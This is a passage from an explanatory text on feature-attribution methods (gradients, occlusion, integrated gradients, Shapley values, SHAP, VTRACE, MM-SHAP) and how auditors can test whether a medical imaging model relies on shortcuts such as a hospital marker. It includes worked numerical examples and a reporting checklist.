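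They apply it to a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their formula, diabetes adds 40 to the blood glucose reading and each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4, so a breakfast of 100 units has the same effect as the disease. Ordinary Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is reasonable when interpreting a high glucose reading, because the breakfast would explain it, but eating a large breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes. The causal version assigns breakfast an attribution of zero. However, it requires the auditor to supply the causal diagram, and nobody has one for the pixels of an X-ray.

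It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals to recordings from electrodes in one epilepsy patient's brain and trained classifiers to detect them. Channels without an added signal were rarely among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and spread over many channels. This result offers some reassurance for similar recordings, but it comes from simulated signals and a single patient's recordings, and it may not hold for images.

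In the example, the model uses sex, but sex does not predict the disease. A large score for sex therefore becomes an error when someone offers it as evidence that sex predicts the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues themselves note that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs a list of every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A regulator worried about discrimination needs to know what the model does with sex. Here, using sex makes the model equally accurate for men and women, and without it the model could not distinguish ill women from healthy men.

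Many attribution methods began as algorithms, with no stated question they were meant to answer. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) argues that a link is missing between the technical problems these methods solve and the decisions people want to base on them. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose between methods mainly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition. An auditor who chooses a method because its heatmaps match their intuition is selecting for plausibility.

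### What generated the labels and what moves the model

An attribution can be graded against either the features responsible for the label in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the two and adopts the model's behaviour as its standard, even where the model has learned a spurious correlation.

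In the blood test example, only the reading is associated with the label, but both the reading and sex influence the model. This mismatch can occur even in artificial data whose labelling rule the researcher wrote, because an accurate model may follow a different rule. *AttributionLab* (2023) addresses this by designing the network as well as the data, so that the researcher knows what the network computes.

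An audit of the hospital marker has to examine both the model and the data. Testing the model can show whether it responds to the marker, but identifying the marker as a shortcut also requires the data, because a shortcut has to predict the label. Suppose pneumonia were equally common at every hospital, but one hospital's scanner produced darker images. A model could then use the marker to correct for brightness. Replacing the marker could change the model's scores, even though the model would be using it as a suppressor rather than as a sign of disease.

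Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, created both situations with photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.92 on test photographs with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Other networks were trained on photographs in which half the dogs and half the cats had the watermark, and they scored about 0.89 on both test sets. These networks might still use the watermark, for instance to subtract it from the fur underneath, but they had not learned it as a sign of a dog. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark in both cases, so telling the two kinds of network apart required comparing their performance across the test sets.

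### One patient, all patients, and retrained models

Reliance in a single prediction can look quite different from average reliance. With the average patient as the baseline, the ill woman's output of 1 comes entirely from her sex code. For the ill man, the reading contributes 2 and the sex code −1. If an auditor averages the sex code's contributions over all four kinds of patient, the positive and negative ones cancel to 0. Averaging their absolute values instead gives 1, the same as for the reading.

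An average can also hide reliance that is limited to a small group. Suppose the pneumonia model uses the marker for only 20 of 1,000 patients, whose X-rays are too blurred to show the lungs. Scrambling the marker can then change the error rate by at most two percentage points, even though the marker may decide the model's prediction for each of those 20 patients.

The auditor must also say whether the claim is about one fitted model, the training procedure that produced it, or the relationship between features and label in the world, a distinction drawn in *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026). A common technique removes a feature, trains a new model without it, and compares the errors. This shows whether the training procedure can produce an equally accurate model without the feature. Model A from the previous section depends entirely on its first feature, but a new model trained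 without that feature would use the other copy of the label and score just as well. A hospital that has already bought a model needs to know what that model relies on, which retraining doesn't show.

### Information that is present but not used

A model may contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a researcher can tell which hospital an X-ray came from using only the pneumonia network's internal numbers. The network then contains information about the hospital, but if its final step multiplies those numbers by zero, the hospital makes no difference to the score. To show that the network uses this information, the researcher has to change the information and see the output change.

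For example, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on the records of 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), so editing the BMI column could not change the model's output. Scores designed to be true to the data still gave BMI some credit, because it is correlated with features the model did receive, while scores designed to be true to the model gave it none. Chen and colleagues note that crediting an omitted feature can still be useful if the feature is sensitive and the auditor suspects that the model depends on it through correlated features.

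The blood-test model shows that a model can also use information that cannot be worked out from its output. It uses sex for every patient, but its outputs are the same for ill men and ill women, and for healthy men and healthy women. An auditor who looked only for differences in scores between the sexes would find none and might wrongly report that the model does not use sex.

### A claim about the marker that could fail

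"The model relies on the hospital marker" is too vague to refute. An auditor who finds no effect from nudging pixels can always move on to scrambling, and then to another baseline. A testable version states the feature, the change, the output, the population and the threshold before anyone runs the test:

> Among test patients without pneumonia at the hospital with the fewest cases, the share who score above 0.5 rises by at least five percentage points when we replace the hospital's marker with that of the hospital with the most cases and leave the rest of the X-ray and the note unchanged.

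Each part could have been different, and the result would then have answered a different question.

| Part | Choice in this claim | An alternative and what it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The rectangle containing the marker | The whole corner, which would include part of the shoulder |
| Change | Swapping in another hospital's marker | Painting over the marker, which tests the effect of having none and may produce an off-distribution input |
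| Output | Share of patients above the cut-off | Average score, which could rise without changing any decision |
| Population | Patients without pneumonia at one hospital | All patients, among whom rises and falls could cancel out |
| Threshold | Five percentage points | Any detectable change, which a large enough test set might reveal even if it were trivial |

The threshold should depend on the consequences. A five-point rise would mean 50 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy patients, and the hospitals can decide whether that is tolerable. If the model flagged 40 of 1,000 healthy patients with the original markers and 110 with the swapped ones, the rise would be seven points and the claim would hold for that sample. If it flagged only 60 with the swapped markers, the rise would be two points and the claim would fail.

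A result from one sample can be due to chance, so the auditor should also fix a margin of error in advance, for example by requiring the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie above five points. Testing many features makes false findings more likely. If an auditor tests 20 regions of the X-ray for any effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and none of them matters, on average one will still appear to have an effect. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the expected proportion of false findings among those reported, which is often enough in a first search for features the model may rely on, and limiting the chance of even one false finding when the auditor wants to confirm a suspicion.

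## Computing feature attributions and reading the numbers

The claim about the hospital marker names its suspect in advance. An auditor who has no suspect yet needs a score for every feature, and there are several ways to compute one. A function of two features is enough to show how the main methods work and why their results differ:

f(a, b) = 2a + 4ab²

Suppose a model computes this function, both features equal 1 for the patient, and 0 means a feature is absent. The output is 2 + 4 = 6 for the patient and 0 at the baseline. The first term depends only on a. The second term is an interaction, a part of the output that arises only when features act jointly, because it is zero unless both features are present.

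### Gradients

The gradient introduced earlier is, for each feature, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken with the other features held fixed. In the example,

∂f/∂a = 2 + 4b² = 6
∂f/∂b = 8ab = 8

so raising b by 0.01 would raise the output by about 0.08. A neural network computes its output in one forward pass through its layers, and a single backward pass then gives the gradients for all the inputs at once. No other method is cheaper. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain, using gradients amounts to treating the model as linear in the neighbourhood of the input, with the gradients as its weights.

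The gradient's linear approximation can be poor further from the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the output is 0.993, all of it due to x, but the gradient is only 0.034 because the curve has levelled off. Units inside a neural network can level off in the same way, so a feature that contributed a lot may have a gradient near zero.

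There are two common variants. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 6 and 8 again because both features equal 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, which makes heatmaps less speckled.

### Occlusion

Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline and records how far the output falls:

occlusion score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

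Without a, the output is 0, so a gets a score of 6. Without b, the output is 2, so b gets a score of 4. The scores add up to 10 although the output is 6, because the interaction contributes 4 and removing either feature eliminates it, so it is counted twice.

Occlusion can also understate how much a model relies on an input. Suppose a model returns 1 if either the X-ray or the note points to pneumonia, and for one patient both do. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0, even though removing both would change the output to 0.

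The method requires one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. A 224 by 224 pixel X-ray divided into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 patches, so a full map takes 197 runs. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals, but an X-ray with a patch blacked out may fall outside the model's training distribution.

### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Instead of taking the gradient only at the patient's input x, the method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature has travelled:

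IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, both features equal α at every point on the line. The gradient for a is 2 + 4α², which averages 2 + 4/3 ≈ 3.33, and the gradient for b is 8α², which averages 8/3 ≈ 2.67. The two scores add up to 6.

Integrated gradients attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Each small step along the straight line from the baseline to the input changes the output by the sum, over all features, of the feature's gradient times the change in that feature. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the total difference in output.

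In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points. In the example, four evenly spaced points (α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 3.31 and 2.63, which add up to 5.94. The shortfall of 0.06 is the total error, which the auditor can calculate without knowing the exact scores. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the method's inventors found 20 to 300 steps enough to bring the result within 5 per cent. The method therefore takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a single gradient, and it works only for models that have gradients, which excludes decision trees.

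### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a model, the members are the features. We add them to the baseline one at a time, record how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all d! orders of the d features. For each order, S is the set of features that come before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. In the example, v is 0 with no features, 2 with a alone, 0 with b alone and 6 with both.

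| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 | 4 |
| b, then a | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The scores also add up to 6. In the either-or model above, each modality would get ½, because whichever is added first gets all the credit.

Four methods have now produced four different pairs of numbers for the same model and patient.

| Method | a | b | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
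| Gradient | 6 | 8 | 14 | How fast would the output change if this feature alone changed slightly? |
| Occlusion | 6 | 4 | 10 | How far would the output fall if this feature alone went to its baseline? |
| Integrated gradients | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6 | How much of the output builds up through this feature as all features move from the baseline together? |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 6 | How much does this feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? |

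All four pairs are correct. The last three methods all give a the 2 from the first term, and differ only in how they assign the 4 from the interaction. Occlusion gives the full 4 to each feature, and the Shapley value gives 2 to each. Integrated gradients gives one third of the 4 to a and two thirds to b, because b is squared. The gradient reverses the ranking, because a small change in b has more effect at this input than a small change in a. Reading the 8 as b's share of the credit would give b more than the whole output.

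For a linear function such as f = 2a + 4b, all four methods give the same scores, 2 and 4. Even when a method satisfies completeness, its two scores cannot show how much of the output came from the features acting together. A reader who saw only the earlier Shapley values of 4 and 2 could not tell that b has no effect without a. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients acknowledges that it does not address interactions between features.

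Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total, interchangeable features must get equal scores, a feature that never changes v must get zero, and the scores for the sum of two models must be the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients also has uniqueness theorems, based on other conditions. Researchers found counterexamples to the original one, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved four replacements in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. So although people often cite Shapley's theorem as a reason to prefer Shapley values, the choice between the methods depends on which conditions suit the auditor's question.

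### Sampling, LIME and SHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. That means 4 model runs for two features, more than a million for 20, and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches of an X-ray. Most programs therefore estimate the values by sampling. The simplest method draws random orders of arrival and averages each feature's contribution over them. A hundred orders of 196 patches take about 19,600 runs. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Ensembles of decision trees are an exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to compute exact values quickly.

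Another approach starts from LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME switches random sets of features off, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear function to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the squared difference between the outputs of g and the model, giving more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, and usually includes a penalty that limits the number of features. The fitted coefficients are the scores. They describe g, a simple approximation of the model near this patient, so they can be misleading if g fits the model poorly.

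In the two-feature example, the model outputs 0 with neither feature present, 2 with only the first, 0 with only the second, and 6 with both. No linear function fits all four outputs exactly, so the scores depend on how the fit weights the four combinations. With equal weights and no penalty, the scores are 4 and 2. If each absent feature halves a combination's weight, still with no penalty, they become 4.67 and 2.67.

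Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed in 2017 that one particular choice of weights makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For an altered input with k of the d features present, the weight is

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the fit has to match the model exactly in those two cases. This forces the scores in the example to add up to 6, and the result is 4 and 2. Lundberg and Lee called their family of methods SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and this version KernelSHAP. With many features it too relies on a sample of combinations, so two runs can give different scores for the same prediction.

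### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the source tag on the horse pictures. At each layer, every unit passes its share of the output score back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and computing the scores for all the inputs takes one backward pass. One widely used version of the rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in networks with ReLU units and no bias terms.

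Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient. This produces a coarse map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. The map may show which part of an X-ray mattered, but its scores do not add up to the network's output.

### Changing the baseline

The baseline in the example was 0 for both features. Suppose we change the baseline of b to 1, perhaps because 1 is the value for a typical patient. Adding b then never changes the output, since b already has the value 1, so its Shapley value falls from 2 to 0. The output at the new baseline is still 0, so a gets the full 6. Occlusion and integrated gradients give the same result, while the gradient stays at 6 and 8 because it uses no baseline.

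The model still squares b and multiplies it by a. The new score of 0 means only that b does not account for any difference between this patient and the new baseline. Likewise, if an auditor explains a patient's score by comparing the X-ray only with others from the same hospital, all of them carry the same hospital marker, so the marker gets an attribution of 0 however heavily the model relies on it. To detect that reliance, the auditor has to include X-rays from other hospitals in the comparison.

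Many attribution programs for images use a black image as the default baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so with this default, black pixels always score zero. A black baseline is therefore a poor choice for X-rays, where air looks dark. A model might correctly recognise a collapsed lung by the black gap beside it, but the heatmap would leave the gap blank.

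Sarpong and Commey advise against black baselines for nearly all images and suggest a blurred copy of the image or an average image instead. Another option is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. Choosing a different baseline means asking a different question, so they consider dependence on the baseline a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only possible one.

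### Filling in absent features

With a set of real patients as the baseline, v(S) becomes an average. The program keeps the features in S at this patient's values and fills in the others from the data. It can do so in two ways:

- Independently: take the absent features from randomly chosen patients, regardless of the values in S.
- From the correlation: take them only from patients who share this patient's values for the features in S.

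The two give the same scores when the features are statistically independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much they can differ otherwise, using a simple case that is the same as Model A earlier, which receives two identical copies of the label and returns the first. Half of the patients are ill, so the average output is ½. For an ill patient, both features are 1 and the output is 1, so the difference to divide between the two features is ½.

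| Features known | Average output, independent | Average output, from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row, where we know that the second feature is 1 and have to fill in the first. If we fill it in independently, it is 1 for half of the patients. If we use the correlation, it is 1 for all of them. Independent filling therefore gives the first feature all of the credit, with shares of (1, 0). Correlated filling gives the credit to whichever feature is added first, so averaging over the two orders gives shares of (½, ½), even though the model doesn't use the second feature.

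Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling. They regard a program's inputs as the causes of its output, so finding out what an input does means setting it to a value and leaving the others alone. The computation doesn't depend on how the features came to be correlated in the world. Chen and colleagues call the resulting scores "true to the model", and these scores did better in their experiment with loan applicants.

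Correlated filling also hides differences between models. Model B returns the second feature, and Model C returns 1 only if both features are 1. All three models give the same outputs for real patients, so correlated filling assigns them the same shares, (½, ½). Independent filling gives (1, 0) for Model A, (0, 1) for Model B and (½, ½) for Model C.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found further problems with correlated filling using data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also got credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data meant that no two patients shared a value for any feature, so fixing one feature left only the patient being explained. Whichever feature came first therefore got all the credit, and since each feature comes first equally often, all ten got the same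 score. Grouping patients with similar values reduces this problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

One argument for correlated filling is that independent filling can run the model on patients who don't exist, such as those in the example whose two features disagree. With real records, it might combine one patient's pregnancy with another's prostate cancer, and the model's output for that combination may be meaningless.

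Some researchers also care more about the data than about the model. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Scores with correlated filling, which are "true to the data", identified more of the 40 genes because they attributed some importance to genes the model didn't use. This would be useful to a biologist choosing genes for further experiments. Chen and colleagues note that researchers in this field often use a different type of linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, which reduces the need for correlated filling.

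*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends correlated filling for models whose inputs are highly correlated. That is risky advice for an audit, because high correlation is when this method credits features that the model ignores. Someone who wants to know whether a particular model relies on the marker should use independent filling, while keeping the filled-in images as realistic as possible. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the wider argument as a controversy.

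The name "SHAP" covers more than one way of filling in missing features, so it doesn't identify which one a study used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using values that follow the correlations between features, but approximated it by filling in features independently, which is easier to compute. TreeSHAP offers both an independent version and one that partly follows the correlations in the training data.

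### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues examined how often such differences arise in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees were concerned when methods gave different top features, different rankings of those features, or opposite directions for a feature's effect on the output, but not when the scores only differed in size.

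The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both scored the same image regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

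Their measure of shared top features is less informative for the dataset on criminal defendants, which has only seven features. The researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three, and random lists would share 3.6 on average. The other measures had more room to show disagreement. In that dataset, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is unsurprising because gradients and SmoothGrad measure rates of change, while the other two methods also multiply by the size of the feature or its distance from a baseline.

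Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They picked KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

One response has been to train models whose explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets a developer adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This may help a developer who wants a simpler model, but it does not help an auditor explain an existing model. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods that share a bad baseline can agree on a misleading answer.

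### A checklist for reporting attributions

In a taxonomy published in July 2026, Sarpong and Commey trace many of these disagreements to five choices: the meaning of a feature's absence, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the set of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. Not all of these choices apply to every method. They hold that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

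When two attribution methods disagree, an auditor can check the possible causes in order. The auditor first makes sure that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then compares the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and finally measures each method's sampling error by rerunning it with more samples. The disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. In the worked example, integrated gradients and Shapley values used the same output, features and baseline and had no sampling error, so their disagreement reflected a real difference in how they divide an interaction between features.

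The taxonomy ends with a ten-item reporting checklist. For the pneumonia model, a completed version might look like this.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The network's score for one patient, before conversion to a probability |
| 2. Features and display | 196 image patches, with positive and negative scores in different colours |
| 3. Baseline | 200 X-rays drawn equally from all the hospitals |
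| 4. Meaning of absence | Independent filling from those X-rays |
| 5. Path or sampling design | Random orders of arrival |
| 6. Guaranteed properties | Exact scores add up to the difference from the average output |
| 7. Approximation error | 500 orders, the random seed and a margin of error for each patch |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the heatmap changes when the network's weights are replaced with random ones |
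| 9. Faithfulness and stability | How fast the score falls as the top patches are removed, and how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Patches from different patients form unrealistic images |

Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would let another researcher reproduce a heatmap and notice, for example, that all 200 baseline X-rays came from one hospital, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will interpret the scores correctly.

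The first item also requires the auditor to state whether the scores describe one prediction or combine many. The SHAP software ranks features by their average absolute score over the dataset. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers, all of whom used such rankings, although some knew that an average can hide a feature that is rarely present but very influential. The researchers then showed seven of them additional rankings, including one by the range between a feature's highest and lowest scores. They became less certain that they understood the model, which was probably an improvement, since the first ranking had left out much of what the model did. They also worried about how long it would take to compare several rankings.

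### Language and vision-language models

The methods above assume a single output number and a manageable list of features. A language model produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vision-language model also receives the image as a series of patches. The auditor must choose whether to explain one word, the final answer or the whole response, and whether to score tokens, sentences or documents. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem. They add that integrated gradients requires too much computation to be practical for models with a trillion parameters, because it needs many passes through the model.

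The usual choice of output is the log-probability of the text the model produced, which is a single number. An auditor can then remove parts of the input and measure how much less likely that text becomes.

Attribution is also harder for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because a patch of the image may affect a word in the reasoning, which then affects the answer. A method that measures only direct effects will credit the reasoning and give little credit to the image. In one example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the important evidence was an officer's cap, which direct attribution ranked 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

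Their method, VTRACE, begins by scoring how much each token contributes directly to each later one. It takes these scores from the model's attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, and places them in a table W. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, multiplying again gives those that pass through two, and so on. The total is

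R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where γ sets the weight of longer paths and I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a finite number of terms because tokens can only affect later ones. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.8 to the word "badge", which in turn contributes 0.5 to the answer. With γ = 1, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, five times its direct contribution.

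Yuan and colleagues also found that existing methods rank text above images when they score both together. In one case, the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but neither of two earlier methods ranked an image patch among its top ten tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE corrects for this by rescaling the image scores to match an estimate of the image's overall contribution.

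The evaluation compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, mainly using Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One test removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model's original response became less likely. On the main measure of this drop, with image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE did 18 per cent better on average than the strongest alternative on each question set. In the reverse test, which restores tokens in order, VTRACE scored 0.610 in full, 0.602 without the rescaling and 0.470 without the indirect paths, so tracing indirect paths mattered most.

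Both tests alter the input but keep the model's original reasoning, so they measure how far the input supports text the model has already written. Without the image, the model might have written different reasoning and still reached the same answer, as the models in *Mirage* often did. VTRACE also discards negative contributions between tokens, so its scores cannot show where one token's influence opposed the others.

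Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. VTRACE fills in its table once and reuses it for every part of the response, so explaining all the generated tokens took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for a single passage. For inputs and responses totalling about 3,000 tokens, it needed 31 gigabytes of memory, while a version of relevance propagation adapted to these models needed 87.

Access is a bigger problem for outside auditors. VTRACE uses the model's internal activations, which companies do not normally provide for commercial models. ReAGent, one of the seven alternatives, only replaces input tokens and measures how the model's predictions change. It scored lowest of all eight methods on every set of questions when the researchers restored image and text tokens together.

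## Measuring reliance on whole modalities

An auditor who has a heatmap of the X-ray and a set of highlighted words in the note may still not know whether the pneumonia model used the X-ray at all. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes nearly the same case. The heatmap marks hazy areas of the lung, the highlighting marks the word "cough", and a clinician would find both sensible. But each map shows only how credit divides within its own modality, so the auditor could see these same maps whether the model combined the two sources or used only the word "cough". To compare the modalities, the auditor needs to score both on one scale.

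### Drops in accuracy

Accuracy is the most familiar scale. The tests of benchmarks without their images used it, but a blank image is an off-distribution input, and some models refuse to answer when they get one. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, swap the modality instead. Each test question keeps its wording but gets the image of another question, chosen at random:

perceptual score = (accuracy with the original inputs − accuracy with the modality swapped) / Z

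This method uses the same scrambling as Fisher and colleagues' reliance ratio, but scrambles a whole modality and takes a difference instead of a ratio. The divisor Z can be either the model's own accuracy, which gives the fraction of that accuracy that depends on the modality, or the largest possible improvement over always giving the most common answer, which makes easy and hard tasks easier to compare.

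LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, answered 69.0 per cent of a large set of questions about photographs correctly. With the images swapped, it scored 36.5 per cent, and with the questions swapped, 27.4 per cent. Accuracy fell by 32.5 points in the first case and 41.6 in the second, so by this measure LXMERT relied somewhat more on the text. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 31.4 per cent, only slightly less than LXMERT scored with the wrong images.

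The score is more useful when broken down by type of question. The model CSS had the best accuracy on a related test set, but on yes-or-no questions it scored 83.1 per cent with the right images and 82.5 per cent with the wrong ones. Gat and colleagues suspected that CSS owed its lead to extra training examples, which had moved the proportions of "yes" and "no" closer to those in the test set. They trained an older model on the same examples without altering any image or question, and that model came within 0.4 points of CSS overall.

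Random swaps give some patients an X-ray from someone with the same diagnosis, as in the earlier shuffling example. Such a swap can even help the model, for example when a clear X-ray of one ill patient replaces a blurred X-ray of another. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes can move the score in opposite directions and cancel out, and it proposes measuring them separately.

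### Wrong answers and mismatched captions

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to basing the measure on accuracy at all. Suppose the pneumonia model mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for disease. The X-ray determined the answer, but because the answer was wrong, removing the X-ray cannot reduce the model's accuracy on this patient. The case adds nothing to the measured importance of the image, and may even lower it if the model happens to be right with another patient's X-ray.

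Their other objection concerns tasks where the model judges whether an image and a caption match. Given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model compares the two and answers "no match". If we replace the photograph with one of a bus, "no match" is still correct, so accuracy stays the same and the image scores zero, even though the task is impossible without it.

Parcalabescu and Frank therefore measure contributions to the model's output, whether or not the output is correct. MM-SHAP computes a Shapley value φ for every text token and every image patch, then adds up the absolute values within each modality:

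Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over the text tokens
Φ_I = Σ |φⱼ| over the image patches
text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

The image gets the remaining share. If two patches have values of 0.30 and −0.10, and two words have 0.15 and 0.05, then Φ_I is 0.40 and Φ_T is 0.20, so the image's share is 67 per cent. The signed values would have summed to 0.20 for each modality. Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because they want to know whether a modality is active, regardless of which way it pushes the output.

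MM-SHAP sums the absolute values of token scores, so small errors cannot cancel. It estimates these scores from a sample of token combinations, which gives even irrelevant tokens small non-zero scores, and these add up more in a modality with many tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this by cutting the image into more patches when the text is longer.

Gat and colleagues had found that the models they tested relied more on text, while another group had found that images mattered more. The MM-SHAP results in 2022 complicated this disagreement, because the balance differed between models. On a benchmark of captions with small errors, the average text share was 51 per cent for CLIP, 42 per cent for LXMERT, and between 56 and 62 per cent for four versions of ALBEF.

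LXMERT's accuracy at counting objects fell from 69 to 43 per cent when the test no longer favoured small numbers, but its text share moved by only one point.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that Gat and colleagues were wrong about LXMERT's preference for text, but part of the difference comes from the task. The 42 per cent is for captions. On questions about photographs, the task that Gat and colleagues used, LXMERT's text share under MM-SHAP was 51.5 per cent. The measures also differ, since Gat and colleagues measured lost accuracy and MM-SHAP measures changes in the output.

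### Image and text as two players

If the auditor treats each modality as a single player, Shapley values no longer require sampling, because four runs of the model cover every combination. Let v be the output with neither modality, v(I) with the image only, v(T) with the text only, and v(IT) with both. "Without" a modality means that a reference input takes its place. The output then splits into three terms:

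image term = v(I) − v
text term = v(T) − v
interaction = v(IT) − v(I) − v(T) + v

The three terms add up to v(IT) − v, the difference between the patient's output and the reference output. The interaction is what remains of this difference after subtracting the effect of each modality alone. A modality's ordinary Shapley value is its own term plus half of the interaction.

Three models that all go from 0 to 3 show what the halving conceals.

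| | Needs both | Needs either | Adds them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with image only | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Output with text only | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Output with both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Image term | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Text term | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Interaction | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Shapley values (image, text) | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Fall when one modality goes | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

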